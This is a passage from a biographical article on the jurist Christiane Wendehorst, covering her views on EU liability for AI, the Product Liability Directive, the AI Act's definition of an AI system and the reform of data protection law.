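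This problem does not arise with self-driving cars in most EU countries, where the owner of any car is strictly liable for the harm it causes and must have insurance. It therefore makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a computer was driving.

In the case of the robot, Wendehorst would first make it easier to claim against the producer. She and Yannic Duller proposed a rule for this in a 2021 study for the European Commission, and she repeats it in the Cambridge chapter. The victim would only have to prove an incident that might be specifically related to the AI, such as the robot suddenly moving towards them. Stumbling over a switched-off robot would not be enough.

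She would also make operators strictly liable for large cleaning machines, lawnmowers and delivery vehicles in public spaces. She would apply the rule to machines with human drivers too, because the victim's injury is the same. But she would exclude small robot vacuum cleaners, which rarely cause serious harm by themselves. Otherwise, millions of businesses would need extra insurance, which would "benefit no one but the insurance industry".

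By the time of the explainer, she was less sure that accidents required a new liability regime. Cars, aircraft and railways already fall under strict liability in most member states, and legislatures could extend those statutes to the few remaining machines. She also suspected that proving a defect would be easier than many feared. A judge might well infer one from a robot's sudden movement without requiring the victim to analyse its code.

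#### A bank's software refuses a loan

In her second kind of case, a bank uses flawed software to assess a customer's creditworthiness and refuses a loan. The customer, who urgently needs cash, has to sell a business for less than it is worth.

If a clerk had negligently made the same mistake, the bank would have been liable. But in many legal systems it can avoid liability for the software's mistake by showing that it bought the system from a recognised company and used and monitored it properly. The customer cannot claim against the producer either, because product liability normally covers only personal injury and property damage. Wendehorst calls this an "accountability gap", in which a company can "hide behind the AI".

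Wendehorst thinks strict liability would be the wrong remedy here because it would compensate too many people. It requires little more than proof that the system caused the harm. That is enough for an injury such as a broken leg, since the law protects people's bodies against almost any interference. But anyone refused a loan or a job may lose money, and most refusals are lawful.

She made this objection to the Parliament's 2020 draft, which extended strict liability to some non-physical harm that causes financial loss. Under the draft, a candidate could have claimed full compensation even if recruitment software had advised against them for good reasons and without discrimination. A liability rule for such cases therefore needs a standard for courts to decide whether the assessment was wrong.

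She proposes making the bank liable for its software as it would be for a clerk. The software would have to make a proper assessment under the criteria in the law or those the bank has announced. If no human could do the same task, a court would compare the software with other technology that the bank could reasonably have used. The customer would not need to show that the bank's managers were at fault or that the software was defective.

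In its basic form, this rule gives the customer a claim only where national law would already hold the bank liable for a clerk's mistake, so differences between countries would remain. Wendehorst outlines a uniform European rule as a further step. The customer would still have to show that the assessment was wrong, which is difficult without access to the bank's data.

#### Producer or operator?

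Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law in Berlin, disagrees about who should mainly be liable. Wagner (2023) supported the European Commission's decision to drop the Parliament's draft and make producers more liable, and opposed shifting responsibility to operators. One reason to favour his view is that a producer can improve a self-learning machine's design, whereas its user often cannot. This argument is strong for the cleaning robot, but product liability helps the bank's customer only if it also covers financial loss.

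### The new Product Liability Directive

Danda notes in *Neue Europäische Produkthaftung* that some lawyers describe the EU's liability reform as a third wave of digital legislation, after contract law and data law. Wendehorst worked on all three through the ELI.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the old Product Liability Directive, from 1985, covered software sold on its own. The directive covered only defects that were present when the producer first put the product on the market, so a harmful update two years later could fall outside it.

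In 2022 Wendehorst and six other jurists published the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive*. It built on a draft she had written in 2021/22 and also shared with the European Commission, as she explains in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Wendehorst 2026). The Commission made its own proposal in September 2022, and the EU legislature adopted Directive (EU) 2024/2853 in October 2024. In *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, Wagner (2025) calls the new directive a complete overhaul of the 1985 text.

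The directive covers movable goods and software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also lets people claim for more kinds of harm. *EU Product Liability Directive* (Ebert, 2025), a presentation from the reinsurer Munich Re, lists medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of data not used professionally.

#### Comparison with the ELI draft

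Wendehorst's own earlier draft had a separate rule fixing the moment at which a product must be safe. The ELI draft instead made this moment one of several factors in judging whether a product is defective, and the Commission later did the same in the directive. The difference between the two approaches mainly affects who has to prove what.

Chapter III of the ELI draft would have made companies liable for breaking their duties under product safety and market surveillance law, linking compensation directly to rules such as those in the AI Act. The legislature did not adopt the chapter, partly, according to Wendehorst, to avoid making a separate directive on AI liability redundant.

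The person knocked over by the cleaning robot has a better chance of compensation under the new directive than under the old. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury, or if the producer fails to obey an order to disclose relevant evidence. The producer can try to rebut the presumption. The bank's customer gains nothing, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination as such.

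Wendehorst called the new Product Liability Directive "an example of successful modernisation" in the title of a 2024 article ("Die neue Produkthaftungsrichtlinie – ein Beispiel gelungener Modernisierung"). Her 2026 statement is more critical of some details. She considers the definition of the manufacturer's "control" one of the directive's weak points. This definition helps determine how long a producer is liable for software after the sale.

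#### Putting the directive into national law

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products. A German government bill published by the Bundestag would replace the country's product liability act of 1989.

The Bundestag's legal affairs committee held a hearing on the bill on 13 April 2026. The collected expert statements, *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026), include those of Wendehorst and Wagner.

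In her statement, Wendehorst said she had great sympathy for the bill's rule on the timing of a defect, which resembled the one in her own draft, but she doubted whether it complied with the directive. She also asked for confirmation that "software" includes everything the Civil Code calls a "digital product". Otherwise it might remain unclear whether a person could claim for addiction or depression caused by the design of an online game or social network.

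The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, but does not settle whether a single work file on a family computer is enough for the exclusion to apply. For data that people use both privately and for work, Wendehorst recommended looking at which use is the main one.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have left national rules on fault in place but made fault claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they would have presumed that a company's breach of duty had led to the system's harmful output.

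In an explainer published the same month but before the proposal, Wendehorst had predicted a cautious approach of this kind. She warned that easier proof of fault would not close the accountability gap, because the bank could still avoid liability by showing it had been careful. She regretted that her preferred rule, which treats software like an employee, had little chance of adoption. She also wrote that the less a new regime added to national law, the more reason there was to ask whether the EU needed it.

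In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry associations had argued that the new Product Liability Directive, the AI Act and national law were sufficient. In a July 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, the Italian jurist Andrea Bertolini disagreed. He called for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim, so that member states would not develop conflicting rules.

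Wendehorst's earlier arguments fully support neither position. The industry view is plausible for most accidents, but it leaves the bank's customer without a reliable claim. Strict liability would be too broad if it covered every system that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. The Act's list was made for preventive safety measures and includes recruitment and credit-scoring software, for which she considers that proof of causation alone does not justify compensation.

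In her April 2026 statement, she suggested that Germany could adopt the idea behind Chapter III on its own. The German government wanted to avoid "gold-plating" (national rules that go beyond what an EU directive requires) because it expected this to help business. Wendehorst called that expectation largely mistaken. German courts can still develop producers' liability from the general clauses of the Civil Code, and may even reverse the burden of proof, so companies could face similar liability without the predictability of a statute.

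## The AI Act, data protection and present positions, 2021–2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before its proposals on liability. Wendehorst, who says she was closely involved in the early preparations, published two long studies on the subject that year. The Act came into force in August 2024. Much of her work since then concerns which programs count as AI and how the Act fits with the EU's older data protection law, two problems the Act left open.

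### A product safety law for AI

In *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU* (2024), an article for the Austrian interior ministry's police journal, Wendehorst describes the Act as product safety law, which the EU has used for decades to regulate machines, medical devices and toys. The manufacturer must ensure that the product meets basic safety requirements, and either the manufacturer or an outside body checks that it does. Standards bodies supply much of the technical detail, and public authorities monitor the market.

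The AI Act departs from this model mainly by covering discrimination, surveillance and manipulation as well as physical danger, and by also placing duties on businesses and public bodies that use AI. Wendehorst traces the Act's distinction between safety risks and fundamental rights risks to a response that she and other ELI members sent to the Commission in 2020.

She counts six levels of risk in the AI Act. The highest level covers banned practices, such as building a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. The second covers high-risk systems, and the third covers systems with special transparency duties, such as chatbots. Two further levels cover general-purpose models, with stricter rules for the very large ones. Most AI systems belong to the lowest level and have almost no binding rules. The levels can overlap, so a high-risk system may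 also have transparency duties.

A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or if it appears on a list covering eight areas, including employment, essential services, policing and the courts. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A listed system is exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk. A court's general search tool for legal databases might be exempt, because it only helps to prepare a decision.

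### The 2021 studies and the final Act

Wendehorst wrote a 198-page study of the proposed AI Act from a consumer policy perspective for Austria's consumer ministry. She and Yannic Duller wrote a 102-page study of biometric recognition and behavioural detection for the European Parliament. Her 2024 article shows how the legislature eventually dealt with both subjects.

The negotiations added rights for individual consumers, which product safety law normally lacks. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority. A person seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can also demand an explanation from the organisation that used the system. A customer whose bank refuses a loan, for example, could learn what part the software played, which would make it easier to show that the assessment was wrong. But the Act itself gives the customer no claim to compensation.

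The rules on biometrics are strictest for live identification, in which the police compare the faces of people in a public place with a database. The police may do this for only three purposes: to find missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Except in emergencies, they must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. They also need permission from a court or an independent authority. Each country must pass its own law allowing live identification before its police can use it.

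Wendehorst considers the AI Act's rules on live identification out of place. They mostly set conditions for lawful use, but they appear among the Act's prohibitions. The rules on identifying people later from recordings are in the chapter on high-risk systems. Because the live identification rules are among the prohibitions, they have applied since February 2025, whereas the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

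In 2024 Wendehorst and the German jurist Mario Martini published a 1,178-page commentary on the whole Act. She wrote about 220 pages on Articles 1 to 5, which cover the Act's purpose, scope, definitions, staff training and prohibitions. She also wrote a short part on Articles 102 to 113, which amend other EU laws and set out when the rules begin to apply.

### What counts as an AI system?

Wendehorst wrote in 2024 that almost everything about the AI Act's definition of an AI system was unclear. Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions. It must have some autonomy and may adapt after people start using it. The legislature took this wording largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

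Groß (2025), in *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)*, explains why the individual elements of the definition are of little help. Adaptation is optional, "varying levels" of autonomy might include none, and an ordinary motion sensor in a robot also influences its surroundings. This leaves the word "infers" to separate AI from other software.

#### The three-factor approach

Wendehorst, the AI researcher Bernhard Nessler and two colleagues proposed a different test in a German law journal. The University of Vienna's *The definition of „AI system” under the new AI-Act* (2024) presents the proposal as an interdisciplinary answer to legal and technical inconsistencies in the Act's definition. Wendehorst and Nessler then drafted a version for the European Law Institute (ELI), which sent it to the Commission on 11 December 2024, according to the institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European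 Commission's Public Consultation* (2024).

The test has three steps:

1. **Development.** How much did data or expert knowledge contribute to making the system? A program trained on millions of handwriting samples scores high, and one with a few fixed rules scores low.
2. **Use.** Does the program search for a good solution while it is running, or does it only carry out a fixed calculation? A navigation system that looks for a way around a traffic jam does the former.
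3. **Result.** Does the task have a formally correct answer? A tax calculation does, but a credit rating leaves room for judgement.

Each factor is a matter of degree. According to Groß, ChatGPT scores high on all three, while a booking system with fixed rules has none of them to a relevant extent.

Spelling checkers are harder to classify. Wendehorst and Nessler discussed them at an event described in the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025). A checker that only compares each word with a stored list scores low on all three factors. One that has learned from millions of texts scores high on the first factor but may score low on the second if it simply calculates the most likely correction. Its result on the third is mixed, because a dictionary can show whether "form" is a word but not whether the writer meant "from". Whether this checker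 is an AI system therefore depends on the weight of the first factor relative to the other two.

#### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission published its own interpretation of the definition, the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, in February 2025 and formally adopted it in July. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements and treat the ability to infer as the decisive one. They recognise two families of AI techniques, machine learning and methods based on logic or encoded knowledge. They exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding approximate solutions), simple predictions and some systems for mathematical optimisation.

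Wendehorst and Nessler warned at the webinar that the Commission's guidelines could lead to software being misclassified as AI. A spelling checker with a fixed word list would probably be basic data processing, but an old grammar checker with handwritten rules might count as AI because the Commission's examples of AI include classical language programs based on grammatical knowledge.

The treatment of chess is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission excludes a traditional chess program that calculates several moves ahead because it does not need to learn from data. Yet the guidelines list search methods among AI techniques and accept early medical expert systems as AI, although those did not learn from data either. Under the three-factor approach, the case remains difficult but the reasons are clearer, since the program's search for a move would count towards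 AI and the fixed rules for winning would count against it.

Logistic regression, a statistical method that banks have long used to score borrowers, is a more consequential case. The guidelines mention it among established methods outside the definition, though the passage is poorly worded and may cover only systems that speed up other calculations. If the passage is read broadly, a bank's customer could lose the Act's protection because the bank used an older method. The three factors point more towards AI, because the bank derives the score from data and creditworthiness has no formally correct answer.

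In the Commission's defence, its guidelines are not binding, and it tells readers to assess each system individually. It also notes that the Act imposes no duties for the vast majority of AI systems. However, other EU laws use the same definition, so an error can have effects beyond the Act.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the guidelines added to the confusion. Wendehorst agreed in early 2026 at the Science Media Center's press briefing *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, saying that the guidelines constantly contradicted themselves, mixed up separate questions and clearly showed the influence of lobbying. The chess example supports her criticism that they contradict themselves. She gave no evidence at the briefing for the claim about lobbying.

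### A draft reform of data protection law

The GDPR applies both to a village bakery with a list of cake orders and to a company that trades in millions of personal profiles. In a talk summarised in the University of Vienna's *AI Act and GDPR* (2025), Wendehorst discussed whether this equal treatment undermines newer laws that adjust duties to risk. Another talk, described in the University of Vienna's *Squaring the Circle?*, dealt with training AI. Developers need vast amounts of data, but the GDPR requires them to use as little personal data as possible.

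Wendehorst responded with a 27-page draft of an "AI Data Protection Regulation", which would have applied alongside the GDPR and amended the AI Act. She wrote it for a workshop in Vienna on 13 and 14 December 2024 and revised it slightly afterwards. In *Tentative Academic Discussion Draft (version 1.1) of a Regulation* (Wendehorst 2024), she calls it a work in progress and invites criticism.

She and five co-authors then developed a new text for the European Law Institute, whose Council approved it in October 2025. *Simpler, Fairer, More Effective* (2025) draws heavily on her draft but "differs fundamentally" from it. The group shortened and simplified the rules, further reduced the burden on small firms and wrote the changes as amendments to the GDPR itself.

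#### Three sets of duties

The ELI would adjust a company's duties to its size and what it does with data. Large, sophisticated companies would have additional duties for high-risk processing, such as making it easier for people to manage their consent. Small organisations without high-risk processing would have a "light regime". The present GDPR would still apply to everyone else.

The bakery would need a lawful reason to keep its customers' names and would have to store them securely, but most other duties would disappear. If it began high-risk processing, the full set of duties would apply to that activity only. The large data trader would have to make its business more visible, and the very largest companies would need audits.

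The ELI also proposes a list of practices so harmful that even consent could not justify them. People could then click "OK" without reading the terms and still trust that nothing seriously harmful would happen to their data. A second list would exempt harmless processing from the GDPR, such as a sensor holding personal data for a few seconds with proper safeguards. For AI, the ELI wants a clear legal basis for training and narrower special rules for sensitive data, such as health information.

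The ELI anticipates the objection that fewer duties mean weaker protection. It replies that stricter rules for dangerous processing would raise the overall level of protection, and that authorities could concentrate on serious cases. That result depends on adopting both the relief for business and the new protections. Yet the ELI offers its proposals as separate modules that legislators can choose according to their political preferences, so they could adopt the relief without the protections.

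### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. One part would amend the AI Act, and the other would amend the GDPR and other data laws.

#### The GDPR part

The Commission's proposed Article 88c would make it easier to use personal data to develop AI. CertPro's *Excerpt from Heise Online Article* (2025) reports that legal experts and consumer groups feared an "unlimited special legal zone" for AI. They were also concerned about the vague definition of an AI system, because a broader definition could let more companies use the exemption.

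At the press briefing, the German law professor Philipp Hacker objected to the proposed exception for sensitive data. He accepted that developers need such data for training, for example in medical AI. But he saw no reason to relax the rules when someone uses a finished system, since ordinary software would remain under the stricter rules.

Wendehorst called the public outcry "absolutely exaggerated", according to the Science Media Center transcript. She welcomed the Commission's willingness to change the GDPR, which she called a "sacred cow", and considered many of the changes overdue. Her main criticism was that the Commission only removed obstacles and did not also close gaps in the GDPR's protection against high-risk processing by large companies. She still thought the proposal was "better than nothing". Hacker's objection remains strong, because Wendehorst's arguments about the needs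 of AI development mainly concern training.

#### The AI Act part

Only the AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus became law in the summer of 2026. It has been in force since 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). It postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and bans AI apps that create fake nude images.

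Wendehorst had defended a delay at the briefing. She accepted that lobbying by large companies had played some part, but the EU had also failed to prepare the necessary standards and detailed rules in time. She thought it unreasonable to expect companies to comply without them. She was more critical of the plan to make the new dates depend partly on a Commission decision. The final law sets fixed dates.

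The original Act allowed developers to use sensitive data, under narrow conditions, to detect and correct discrimination in high-risk systems. The Commission proposed to extend this rule to other AI systems. Wendehorst had already asked why it did not cover them, and she supported the change in principle, although she thought the rule belonged in the GDPR. The Commission also wanted to relax the duty to train staff in AI. This duty applied even to companies that used AI only for routine office work, and Wendehorst said it had caused panic among businesses and a boom for consultants.

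### Her assessment of the AI Act in 2026

Despite these criticisms, Wendehorst told the journalists that the Act's basic approach was sound. She supported strict rules for high risks and light ones elsewhere, and considered product safety law a workable model. Besides the unclear definition, she criticised poor coordination with other laws, especially the GDPR. She also doubted that the Act would keep up with technology. The Commission had written its proposal before ChatGPT was released, and legislators had to add rules for generative AI later. She asked whether these would be enough for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

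Her fourth criticism concerned communication. The Commission had set out to write a lean law that avoided the GDPR's mistakes, but the public had come to see it as a "regulatory monster" that prevented AI development in Europe, a description Wendehorst rejected. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI who also spoke at the briefing, was more sceptical. He said some companies were giving up AI projects out of fear, though he advised them to go ahead because the Act banned relatively little.

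Glauner also argued that legislators should regulate uses, such as AI in aircraft, rather than the technology itself. The Data Ethics Commission had used similar reasoning in 2019 when it chose to cover all "algorithmic systems". A law organised by use would need no precise boundary between AI and other software. It would still need some general rules, because many uses have no specialised safety regime like the one for aircraft.

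Wendehorst thought it too early to judge how well the AI Act worked, since many countries had not yet passed the accompanying laws. She questioned whether everyone should have to label all AI-generated content, because the effort might outweigh the benefit. Asked about payments to artists whose works companies use to train AI, she said this was mainly a matter for copyright law.

### Posts and honours in 2026

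Wendehorst still holds the Vienna chair, helps lead the Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law and serves as the ELI's Scientific Director. Her University of Vienna profile also lists her as head of the Research Centre for European Legal Development and Private Law Reform. According to the profile, her current research topics include the use of AI in contracts and the reform of data protection law.

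Wendehorst has been a member of the Austrian Academy of Sciences since 2009 and presides over its division for the humanities and social sciences. She is also Vice-President of the Austrian Jurists' Association. The University of Bern's law faculty gave her an honorary doctorate in 2024, and in 2025 she received the Austrian Decoration of Honour for Science and Art.

In 2026 she became a foreign member of the Polish Academy of Sciences, according to her profile at Academia Europaea, which elected her in 2016. The profile still lists her as Vice-President of the ELI, an office she left in 2017. She has also been a member of the International Academy of Comparative Law since 2010 and of the American Law Institute since 2013.
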